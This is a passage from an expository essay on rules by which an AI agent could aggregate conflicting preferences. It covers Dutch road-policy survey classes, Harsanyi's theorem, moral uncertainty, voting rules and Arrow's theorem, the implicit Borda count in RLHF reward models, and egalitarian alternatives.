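| Respondents in favour | 44% | 46% | 81% |

Policy 7 improves safety but raises taxes and lengthens journeys. Policy 11 keeps taxes low and journeys short and prevents some deaths, but it increases injuries. Policy 12 keeps taxes low and improves safety, but it lengthens journeys.

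An agent choosing among the policies also needs to know whether each is better than doing nothing, and the published utilities must be corrected to show this. In the model, the constant for opposing belongs to the status quo, so a policy's gain over the status quo is the utility of its four changes minus the constant. The article's table instead adds the constant to every policy. For the largest class, the four changes in policy 7 are worth −0.967 − 0.328 + 1.92 + 1.41 = 2.035. The table lists 2.035 + 1.52 = 3.555, but the gain is 2.035 − 1.52 = 0.515. The gain is therefore the published utility minus twice the constant.

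| Class (share) | Published utility of 7 | Of 11 | Of 12 | Gain from 7 | From 11 | From 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (14%) | −2.428 | 2.512 | 2.692 | −1.390 | 3.550 | 3.730 |
| Largest (65%) | 3.555 | 2.305 | 5.489 | 0.515 | −0.735 | 2.449 |
| Middle-sized (22%) | −0.395 | 3.595 | 1.645 | −2.875 | 1.115 | −0.835 |
| Weighted sum | 1.875 | 2.612 | 4.273 | −0.479 | 0.257 | 1.919 |

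The survey answers confirm the correction. With the corrected gains, the three-class model predicts that 44, 51 and 80 percent of respondents would support policies 7, 11 and 12, close to the 44, 46 and 81 percent who did. If the published utilities were the gains, the model would predict 73, 93 and 95 percent. The error doesn't affect the ranking of the policies, the 85 disagreements or the pair counts, because it shifts all of a class's utilities by the same amount. It affects only comparisons with the status quo. By the corrected figures, the status quo beats 11 of the 16 policies, including policy 7.

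Of the three policies, the model's error is largest for policy 11, the only one that accepts more injuries in return for lower tax and shorter journeys. People may dislike this trade-off more than its separate effects would suggest. When Chorus and colleagues added a penalty for taboo trade-offs to a plain logit, they estimated it at 0.44, nearly as large as the penalty for 20 extra minutes of travel a day. But the logit with this penalty still predicted 56 percent support for policy 11, no better than without it, so the aversion doesn't explain the error.

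Chorus and colleagues also doubted that a government should count the aversion when it imposes a policy without consulting citizens, since the citizens are then not making the trade-off themselves. The same doubt applies to an AI that decides on its own.

Each class ranks the three policies differently. The smallest class prefers policy 12, then 11, then 7, but is nearly indifferent between the first two. The largest prefers 12, then 7, then 11. The middle-sized class prefers 11, then 12, then 7, and prefers the status quo to policy 12.

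The weighted sum ranks policy 12 first, 11 second and 7 last. Policy 12 wins easily because the largest class strongly favours it. The largest class also prefers policy 7 to policy 11, which adds about 0.8 to policy 7's side after weighting by class share. The smallest and middle-sized classes prefer policy 11 and add about 0.7 and 0.9 to its side, so it ranks second. The smallest class's 0.7 comes from about 14 people, and it would shrink if the estimates for that class used a smaller scale, even if the class ranked the policies the same way.

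## The case for adding up class utilities by size

Martinho and colleagues took the weighted sum from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, but the rule has an older defence in economics. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if a society is consistent about risk and respects unanimous indifference, it must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Neither condition involves adding utilities, so the theorem can persuade people who don't already favour the rule.

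### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns *prospects*, which are options whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Society's ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. Its axioms require, for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both A and B doesn't reverse a preference between them. When a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, her attitudes to gambles fix a utility for every outcome on a scale from 0 for her worst outcome to 1 for her best. If she is indifferent between a repaired street and a gamble with an 80 percent chance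 of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst, the repaired street gets 0.8. The utility of a prospect is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the two-person case with an example of dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. The same steps work for roads. Suppose Ann and Bob live on different streets and each cares only about their own street. A planner can leave each street alone, repair it or rebuild it. A repair has a utility of 0.8 for Ann and 0.5 for Bob. On society's scale, leaving both streets alone is 0 and rebuilding both is 1.

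1. The planner could toss a coin to decide whether to repair both streets or neither, or toss it to decide which one of the two streets to repair. Either way, Ann and Bob each have a 50 percent chance of a repair, so both are indifferent and society must be too. It follows that repairing both streets is worth as much as repairing Ann's alone plus repairing Bob's alone.
2. Ann is indifferent between a repair and an 80 percent chance of a rebuilt street, and Bob doesn't care what happens on her street. Society must be indifferent as well, so repairing only Ann's street is worth 0.8 × A, where A is the value to society of rebuilding only her street.
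3. By the same reasoning, repairing only Bob's street is worth 0.5 × B.

Society's utility for repairing both streets is therefore the weighted sum 0.8A + 0.5B. The max-min rule fails at step 1. Neither resident minds which toss the planner uses, but the rule favours the toss that repairs both streets or neither, because the other toss always leaves one resident with nothing.

Critics of the theorem attack the same step. As Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject premises of this kind. They may prefer the toss that treats Ann and Bob alike. A defender can reply that neither Ann nor Bob has asked for that toss, so it is unclear for whose sake the planner would insist on it. Greaves also reports the objection that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not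 to their factual beliefs. For example, residents may be indifferent between two road schemes only because they misjudge which junctions are dangerous. An agent could meet this objection by combining the residents' tastes with the best available accident forecasts.

The proof also assumes that the planner can treat each street separately, which isn't possible with a policy like a national car tax that falls on everyone at once. The theorem still holds without this assumption, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, but more than one set of weights may then fit society's ranking.

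### From people to class shares

The three premises do not fix the weights. The weights could even be negative, unless one adds that a prospect is better for society whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum, in which one person may count for more than another.

Weighting everyone equally requires a further premise, impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that with this premise, society can add up everyone's utilities on a single scale. The premise makes sense only if one person's well-being can be compared with another's.

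If every person has the same weight, a class's weight depends only on its share of the population. When all members of a class have the same utilities, adding up over people means multiplying each class's utility by its number of members. Dividing by the whole population turns the member counts into shares, so a class with 65 percent of the people gets a weight of 0.65.

Harsanyi had another argument for the same weights. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and must choose a policy before finding out who. The observer's chance of being in each class equals that class's share of the population. A rational observer would judge each policy by its expected utility, which is the sum of the class utilities weighted by those shares.

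### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities may not measure welfare. Those utilities represent how people rank gambles, and a person can be cautious about gambles without gaining less from each extra unit of welfare.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem with two outcomes for two people. In the first, each person has five units of welfare, and in the second, one has ten and the other has none. Total welfare is ten in both. But if utility is the square root of welfare, total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. Adding up such utilities gives priority to the worse off, as prioritarians recommend. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with this, so the theorem alone doesn't establish the utilitarian view that society should maximize total welfare.

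Harsanyi saw no point in using the utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare, and he dismissed Sen's proposal as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks that Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right to be unmoved by it. In her view, words such as "well-being" had no exact quantitative meaning before decision theory supplied one. Similarly, calling one cube "twice as big" as another could mean that it has twice the width, surface area or volume, and no meaning is correct until somebody chooses one. Harsanyi chose a meaning for "well-being" and then proved his theorem about it. Mongin (1994) restated the theorem in a framework that allows comparison with other well-known arguments for utilitarianism. He concluded that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections, although several questions of interpretation remain open.

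Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen on the logic but conclude from the theorem that a society's attitude to inequality has to match the right attitude to risk. If it is reasonable to refuse a bet that would either double one's welfare or wipe it out, then a planner should give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Since most people would presumably refuse that bet, the theorem may support a sum that protects the badly off more than its critics fear.

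An agent can add up utilities under either interpretation. In practice this is difficult because the theorem requires utilities derived from choices between gambles, and the Dutch survey included no such choices. Whether ordinary choice data can supply suitable utilities on a common scale is an empirical question.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

Philosophers arrived at the same formula from a different problem, which is how a person should act when she doesn't know which moral theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it, and a *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The rule multiplies the choiceworthiness W of an option under each theory by the credence C in that theory and adds the results:

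W(option) = C₁W₁(option) + C₂W₂(option) + …

In one example, Susan has a medicine that she can give to a human, give to a chimpanzee or split between them. She is equally unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters a great deal or not at all. Giving all of the medicine to either patient is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both. If "permissible" is 0, "slightly wrong" is −1 and "extremely wrong" is −10, splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of −1, compared with −5 for each alternative. A person who follows the theory she finds most likely could never split the medicine.

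Another flaw in obeying the most likely theory is that splitting a theory into versions can change which theory is obeyed. Suppose someone gives 60 percent credence to utilitarianism and 40 percent to a rival, then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions. If she gives each version 30 percent, the rival becomes her most likely theory, even though the two versions agree about the choice she faces. Obeying the largest class has the same flaw, because an analyst who divides that class in two may make a smaller class the largest. The weighted sum avoids this, because two halves with the same utilities add up to the same total as the undivided class. This is an advantage when, as in the Dutch study, the number of classes is partly a matter of judgement.

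The main argument for the formula is that moral uncertainty should work like any other uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Sophie, who believes that it is wrong to eat any animal that counts as a person and is unsure whether chickens do. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if what she should eat depended on which kind of doubt it was. Since expected utility is the standard way to handle doubts about facts, they conclude that we should use its counterpart for doubts about morality.

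### Replacing credence with population share

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed building this kind of uncertainty into machines. Martinho and colleagues adopted the core of his procedure but replaced the credence in a moral theory with the share of the population that holds it. They note that shares, like credences, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The formula therefore still works, but shares and credences mean different things and justify different conclusions.

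If a philosopher finds a convincing argument that saving lives matters far more than saving time, an AI that weights theories by credence should change its policies at once, even if no commuter has heard the argument. An AI that weights classes by their share of the population should wait until commuters change their minds. Its weights would also change if thousands of tax-averse drivers moved into the country, even though nobody would have learned anything about ethics.

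Weighting each class's utility by its share of the population gives every resident's preferences equal consideration, whether or not those preferences are morally sound. If the weights were instead an agent's credences in different moral views, the sum would be its best guess about what is right. Baum and Slavkovik draw a similar distinction between aggregating competing moral views, weighted by their probability, and aggregating over people.

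Shares could replace credences if a view's popularity were good evidence of its truth. Bogosian suggested that a machine might set its credences by the proportion of philosophers who endorse each theory. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, implemented his procedure with three language models, trained on data about utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics. They gave the three equal credence because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for each family of theories (32, 31 and 37 percent). Philosophers may have some expertise in moral theory, but whether drivers would accept a €300 tax rise is much better evidence of what they want than of which moral theory is true.

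The argument from moral uncertainty therefore gives the Dutch formula little support, and Harsanyi's argument gives it much more, because an AI that uses class shares represents a divided public rather than doubt about ethics. Whether this would entitle the AI to decide is a separate question.

### Does the largest class dominate?

Defenders of the weighted sum can admit that a large class has a large influence. Each person counts once, so a class of 65 people has 65 times the weight of one person. Giving the three Dutch classes equal weight would make each member of the smallest class count more than four and a half times as much as each member of the largest.

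A larger class doesn't always win, because the sum also depends on how much people care. If a class with share s disagrees with everyone else about two options, it wins only if its preference is more than (1 − s)/s times as strong as the average preference on the other side.

| Share of the class that stands alone | How strong its preference must be, relative to the others' average |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.54 times |
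| 22% | 3.5 times |
| 14% | 6.1 times |
| 1% | 99 times |

This explains why the largest Dutch class often lost when it stood alone, and why the smaller classes always lost when they did. Together, the two smaller classes could defeat the largest if their members cared a little less than twice as much as its members did. The rule answers the objection that the largest class always wins, but it helps a tiny class much less, because its members must feel very strongly to win.

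### Heavy losses for a few

In a sum weighted by class size, many small gains can outweigh severe losses to a few people. Suppose a road scheme would raise the utility of 990 residents by one unit each and lower that of the other ten by 90 units each. The net gain is 990 − 900 = 90 units, so an agent that maximizes the weighted sum would approve the scheme.

Harsanyi's defenders have two replies. The first is that the utilities already reflect how terrible the losses are. If people would accept only a minute risk of losing their home, that loss will have a very low utility, and the scheme will need far larger benefits to pass. The second is that the impartial observer would favor the scheme. A 99 percent chance of gaining one unit and a 1 percent chance of losing 90 give an expected gain of 0.09 units, so even the ten losers would have accepted the scheme before they knew who they were.

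The reply about severity depends on accurate utilities, which the Dutch model can't provide for heavy losses. Martinho and colleagues made utility a straight-line function of each measure, so a tax rise of €3,000 would count as ten times as bad as one of €300. The survey included no tax rise above €300. An agent that extended the line beyond that could badly underestimate how much a ruinous tax bill would harm a household.

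The impartial observer's consent is also hypothetical. Real residents know which street they live on, and the same ten households may lose every time. A defender of the weighted sum must accept this consequence or change the rule. Accepting it can be reasonable, since any government that builds a motorway accepts a few serious injuries in exchange for many shorter journeys. But a planner who thinks some losses are too great to impose on anyone must add a limit to the weighted sum.

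### Extreme utilities and normalization

A small class can also dominate a large one if its utilities are big enough. In the Dutch figures, the smallest class preferred the tax-cutting policy 9 to policy 6 but was outweighed. Multiplying its utilities by three would reverse that result, and multiplying them by 31 would make the AI follow that class in all 120 pairs of policies.

When a class really has that much more at stake, a defender of the weighted sum should welcome the result. A group that faces death ought to outweigh a larger group that faces a delay. But a class's utilities may be large only because of how the analyst set the scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe the same danger for moral theories. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of welfare, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. The total view determines the answer to nearly every real question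 about population if an analyst scales the two theories to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, but the average view does if the analyst scales them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

A common remedy is to *normalize* the utilities, or rescale them so that no class gains influence from the size of its numbers. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a method for moral theories that assigns one value to every theory's worst available option and another to every theory's best. Sen thought such rules were arbitrary, since one could just as fairly equalize something else, such as the sum of a person's utilities over all options. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalize the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread around their average. They argue that only this method gives each theory an "equal say" in proportion to its credence. Bogosian's procedure also equalizes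 the variance, by dividing the values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Martinho and colleagues left this step out, but it would not have changed their ranking of the 16 policies. A new calculation from their coefficients gives standard deviations over those policies of 2.6 for the smallest and largest classes and 2.2 for the middle-sized one. These are so similar that dividing by them keeps the policies in the same order. Lockhart's method also gives that order.

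Normalization can matter more in other cases. In the invented example of the three road policies, the junctions won the weighted sum because the safety class had so much at stake. Its utilities span nine points, while those of the other two classes span only three. Both methods of normalizing shrink the safety class's utilities to a third of their size relative to the others', so the junctions tie with the motorway. Normalizing removes differences that come from the analyst's scale, but it also removes the real differences in how much people care that let small classes win.

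Equalizing the variances can also magnify preferences that hardly exist. In the survey of ethical principles for AI, it would enlarge the largest class's near-zero coefficients, which may reflect only careless answers, until the class had a say in proportion to its share. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend giving theories equal say only when there is no fact about how their stakes compare. They think that if a theory implies little is at stake, its values should reflect that. The same restriction makes sense for classes of people. An agent with good evidence about how much each class cares should use that evidence, and should normalize only when it has none.

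An agent that normalizes must also decide which options to include. Suppose someone adds a fourth road scheme with a utility of −9 for the safety class and a utility within the existing range for every other class. Under Lockhart's method, the safety class's range doubles and its influence over the original three options halves. The motorway now beats the junctions, even though nobody wants the new scheme. Bogosian proposed calculating the standard deviation over a broad, representative set of actions, which would make such manipulation harder. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set difficult to choose and used only the options at hand.

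## The case for counting rankings or votes

An agent could use only the order in which each class ranks the options, instead of normalizing utilities to try to make their sizes comparable across classes. Multiplying a class's utilities by a positive number leaves that order unchanged, so the analyst's choice of scale can't affect the decision. For example, multiplying the smallest Dutch class's utilities by 31 would let that class determine every decision under the weighted sum, but wouldn't change the result of a rule that counts rankings.

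Such a rule also requires fewer assumptions. Someone who denies that one person's 9 means the same as another's can still agree that both people prefer the junctions to the motorway. Residents can check a vote count themselves, and each resident's vote has equal weight. The drawback is that a resident who barely cares has as much say as one who may lose her home.

### Three ways to count

*Pairwise majority* compares options two at a time and picks the one that more people prefer. An option that beats every other option is called a *Condorcet winner*. With only two options, the case for majority rule is strong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that always produces a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

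The *Borda count* uses whole rankings. With three options, a class gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. The agent multiplies each class's points by that class's share and adds up the results for each option.

*My favourite theory* also comes from the debate about moral uncertainty, where it is the rule that a person should follow whichever moral theory she finds most likely. Applied to a population, it lets the largest class decide everything. The agent's decisions are then as consistent as that class's preferences, but the class may be a minority or care little about the outcome. In the four-country survey on AI ethics, the rule would give every decision to the "ethically disengaged" 47 percent, whose preferences were close to zero.

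Under pairwise majority, a class with more than half the population wins every two-way choice if its members vote together, however strong the other classes' preferences are.

The condition that members vote together matters in the Dutch data. The largest class, with 65 percent of the commuters, gains 0.515 from policy 7, so an agent that casts each class's votes as a bloc would adopt it over the status quo, even though only 44 percent of respondents supported it. By the logit formula, members of the largest class support the policy only 63 percent of the time because their gain is so small, and the other two classes mostly oppose it.

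### Policies 7, 11 and 12 again

The table shows the Borda count for the three policies that the Dutch classes disagree about: policy 12 (cheap and safe but slow), policy 7 (safe but expensive and slow) and policy 11 (cheap and fast but with more injuries).

| | Policy 12 | Policy 7 | Policy 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the smallest class (14%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Points from the largest class (65%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
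| Points from the middle-sized class (22%) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda count | 1.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Weighted sum of gains over the status quo | 1.92 | −0.48 | 0.26 |

All three rules for counting rankings choose policy 12, as the weighted sum does, but they differ from it on which policy comes second. Policy 7 beats policy 11 in a majority vote by 65 percent to 36 (the shares are rounded). My Favourite Theory also puts policy 7 ahead, because the largest class prefers it, and the Borda count does so narrowly.

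The weighted sum ranks policy 11 second because the two smaller classes prefer it much more strongly than the largest class prefers policy 7. A majority vote ignores the strength of these preferences. The Borda count reflects it slightly, because the middle-sized class ranks policy 12 between policies 11 and 7, so its preference for policy 11 over policy 7 counts double.

That trace depends on which other options are available. Suppose the agent also considers policy 6, which raises tax and improves everything else. Both smaller classes rank it between policies 11 and 7, while the largest class ranks it above both. The Borda count now gives policy 11 about 0.94 points and policy 7 about 0.65. Policy 12 still wins, but policies 7 and 11 have swapped places even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

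With all 16 policies included, the Borda count and the weighted sum order 116 of the 120 pairs of policies the same way, according to a new calculation from the utilities published by Martinho and colleagues. The next table shows how often each class would get the policy it prefers in the 46 pairs on which the classes disagree.

| Rule | Largest class | Smallest class | Middle-sized class |
|---|---|---|---|
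| Pairwise majority or my favourite theory | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Borda count over all 16 policies | 40 | 24 | 19 |
| Weighted sum | 36 | 28 | 23 |

The agreement is largely due to the survey's design. The survey included every combination of higher and lower tax, travel time, injuries and deaths, so the number of policies a class ranks between two others is a fair guide to how far apart the class considers those two. A real list of options would cover the possibilities less evenly. An official could change the result by adding several near-copies of one policy, much as an extra option can change it when an agent normalizes utilities.

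### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on rankings can avoid every defect of this kind. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, and it concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking for society. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
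- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *No dictator*: no voter's strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.

The Borda count fails independence, as policy 6 showed. Pairwise majority meets all three conditions but may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose 40 percent of residents rank the motorway first, then the junctions, then resurfacing. Another 35 percent prefer the junctions, then resurfacing, then the motorway, and 25 percent prefer resurfacing, then the motorway, then the junctions. The motorway beats the junctions by 65 to 35, the junctions beat resurfacing by 75 to 25, and resurfacing beats the motorway by 60 to 40. Whatever the agent chooses, a majority would prefer something else. The Borda count picks the junctions, and My Favourite Theory picks the motorway.

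If each Dutch class votes as a bloc, no such cycle can occur, but only because the largest class outvotes the others every time. That makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense if the classes are the voters. The "my favourite theory" rule makes the largest class a dictator even when its share is well below half.

So an agent that relies on rankings alone has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings, so it does not show that majority voting usually fails. For example, majority voting never produces a cycle if residents disagree only about how much to spend and each prefers budgets closer to her own ideal. The theorem also does not restrict the weighted sum, which uses more information than rankings but requires comparing utility between people.

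Ignoring the strength of preferences can also leave everybody worse off over a series of decisions. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that my favourite theory sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. He finds the same problem in the Borda count and in normalization by variance. Majority voting among classes has a similar flaw. Suppose three classes of equal size vote on three schemes, each of which gives two classes a gain of 1 and the remaining class a loss of 3. Every scheme passes by two to one, and every class ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Each class would rather have had no schemes at all, so the flaw is clear without comparing one class's utility with another's.

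### A parliament of moral principles

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried these voting rules on real answers. They used the responses of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas in the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, and formalized six principles that might explain those answers:

| Principle | What it tells the car to do |
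|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, including animals |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice the passengers rather than involve pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | Do the same, or stay on course if that is impossible |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

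The researchers calculated the percentage of each respondent's choices that clearly fitted each principle, averaged these percentages over the population, and gave each principle a proportional share of the seats in a parliament of 100. The idea of a moral parliament came from philosophy. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, although they favour a voting method that leaves the outcome partly to chance.

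The parliament then decided the dilemmas by majority vote, the Borda count and "My Favourite Theory", under which the largest group of delegates always decides. The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. They also ran the test with parliaments that were each based on a single respondent's scores.

Kuilman and colleagues concluded that Borda voting seemed to act more in line with what many individuals wanted. But the counts varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six, and they thought it would be misleading to discuss whether Borda's advantage was significant. They warned mainly that the results depend heavily on how one formulates the principles. For instance, they left out virtue ethics because it is hard to turn into a formula, so people who think in those terms had no delegates.

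The principle about years of life illustrates the problem. The researchers assumed that children are 10, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone lives to 85. One adult therefore has as many years left as two seniors, and the principle is neutral between them. If seniors were 65 instead, the car would save the adult under this principle. The number of seats each principle receives also may not reflect what people believe. Saving three humans rather than one fits both sentient and classical utilitarianism, so a single motive can add seats for both.

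The experiment was also a weak test of the Borda count. The rule differs most from majority voting when many voters rank a compromise second, but every dilemma had only two options, so no compromise was available. In this test, the rule differed mainly in letting delegates give both options zero points when their principle offered no guidance.

### The Borda count inside RLHF

Developers of language models may be using the Borda count without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons of people who disagree ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes ideal conditions, including that the pairs to compare are chosen at random.

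When the model's scores best fit the data, each response's predicted number of wins, added up over all its rivals, equals its actual number of wins. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given rival, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates. A response's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale.

One of the examples in the paper involves three responses, A, B and C, and amounts to three classes with the following utilities.

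| Class share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Response A has by far the highest average utility, and 60 percent of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But the Borda count puts B first, because B beats C 90 percent of the time.

No class ranks B last, but 40 percent of annotators rank A last. A new calculation shows that the fitted scores predict that 54 percent of annotators would choose B over A, but 60 percent choose A. Without response C, the model would rank A first.

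The result also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.7 and C's would rise to 1.1, so A would win with 1.2.

With two options, the Borda count follows the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. The researchers add that the opposite policy is also dangerous, because an agent that gives full weight to extreme preferences may serve a small group of extremists.

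They also trained reward models on comparisons that followed two conflicting instructions, to prefer helpful responses or to prefer harmless ones. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of comparison preferred the harmful response in 25 percent of pairs, compared with 52 percent for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4 percent for one trained only on harmlessness. This confirms that pooling produces a compromise nobody specified, but many other ways of averaging would also have produced a rate between the other two. Their simulation is better evidence for the Borda result, because the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility.

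### Choosing the voting rule through the training loss

A reward model learns by minimizing a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the annotators' choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews research that treats such losses as hidden voting rules. A developer who accepts this view can start with a voting rule and look for a loss that implements it.

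*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents losses for two voting rules. The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements, and the *Copeland rule* ranks options by how many majority contests they win minus how many they lose. Both rules select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Kemeny loss is close to 1 for a comparison the scores get wrong and close to 0 for one they get right, however large the gap between the scores. For the three responses above, it would favour the ranking A, B, C, so switching to this loss would change the winner from B to A without any new data.

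In simulations with five to nine options, the standard loss often failed to select the Condorcet winner when annotators had conflicting preferences, while the Kemeny loss always selected it. The evidence for the Copeland loss is weaker. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice in any single pair, but the Copeland rule concerns many pairs at once. As the loss becomes sharper, it approaches −1 for every comparison the scores agree with and +1 for every one they contradict, apart from a small penalty on large gaps. Minimizing the total therefore minimizes the number of contradicted comparisons, which is the Kemeny rule. Developers can get the Copeland rule more simply by training on majority verdicts, which is already common practice.

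The new losses may also be harder to train with. The standard loss corrects a score more strongly the more wrong it is, whereas the Kemeny loss hardly corrects a pair that the model has confidently put in the wrong order. The simulations gave each option its own score and did not involve a language model. Another 2026 approach stays closer to existing practice. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) report in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the standard loss so that the scores respect both unanimity and pairwise majorities.

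Pooling comparisons without recording which annotator made each one limits the choice of aggregation rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and the Copeland rule can be computed from the proportion of annotators who prefer one response to the other in each pair. Those proportions are not enough to count first choices or to apply "my favourite theory", which requires knowing which annotators belong together.

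### Detail and coherence

A single score for each response can't represent a majority cycle, whichever loss the developer uses. Suppose three equally large classes of annotators rank three responses so that two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. The Bradley–Terry formula fits each of these splits only if the preferred response scores ln 2 higher than the other. But the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, and these would add up to 3 ln 2.

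Dong and colleagues use this example to argue that a more detailed reward model can have drawbacks as well as benefits. Reward models describe each response by a list of features and must give the same score to responses with the same features. If the features are crude, the model loses information by treating different responses as identical. If they are detailed enough to distinguish the responses, no set of scores can fit the cycle. The researchers split a reward model's excess error into these two parts and show that richer features reduce the loss of information but can expose more of this conflict.

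They measured both parts of the error on simulated preferences and on datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Richer features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Developers should be careful about concluding that they should use cruder features. A model with more features can always produce the same scores as a simpler model by not using the extra features, so its best possible fit to the pooled preferences can't be worse. In the cycle example, the best fit gives all three responses equal scores whether the features are crude or detailed, and the total error is the same. Crude features merely make an error caused by disagreement between people look like one caused by missing information. Where the total error did rise with more detail, the cause must be how the researchers fitted or restricted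 the scores.

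## The case for protecting the worst-off class

Under the weighted sum and the rules that count rankings, a class's influence grows with its size. Egalitarians object that the members of a small class have done nothing to deserve less. A resident who can't drive may want safe crossings as badly as her neighbours want a faster road to work, and she loses only because fewer people share her situation. The weighted sum approved the road scheme, in which ten residents lose 90 units each and 990 others gain one unit each. An egalitarian agent compares residents one at a time. It cancels the scheme because each of the ten would lose far more from building it than any of the 990 would lose from cancelling it.

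John Rawls made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Like Harsanyi, he asked what people would choose before they knew their own place in society. He thought they would make the worst position as good as possible instead of gambling on a high average. Rawls applied this to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income and opportunity, so applying his argument to single policies and estimated utilities goes further than he did. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly argues that developers of language models should not construct the training objective in a way that systematically disadvantages any group.

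### Three protective rules

The max-min rule, which ranks options by the lowest utility each gives any class, can produce ties. The usual tie-break, *leximin*, compares the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on.

A class's regret for an option is the utility it loses by getting that option instead of its favourite. Under *min-max regret*, the agent picks the option whose largest regret across classes is smallest.

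The *Nash product*, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, starts from a fallback that applies if nobody agrees. The agent multiplies together everyone's gains over the fallback. For three classes with shares s and gains G, that amounts to maximizing

G₁^s₁ × G₂^s₂ × G₃^s₃

Maximising the product of the classes' gains favours classes that have gained little, because raising a class's gain from 1 to 2 increases the product as much as raising it from 10 to 20. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) suggests building either this product or an egalitarian objective into reward models.

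| Rule | Influence of class size | What the agent must compare across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | None | Units and zero points |
| Min-max regret | None | Units |
| Nash product | Grows with the class share | Zero points |

The last column matters because choice data may not provide these comparisons. Adding 5 to all of a class's utilities can change the max-min choice, but it cancels out of the regrets. Multiplying a class's gains by 5 can change the first two rules' choices, but it doesn't change the ranking by Nash product, because it multiplies every option's product by the same number.

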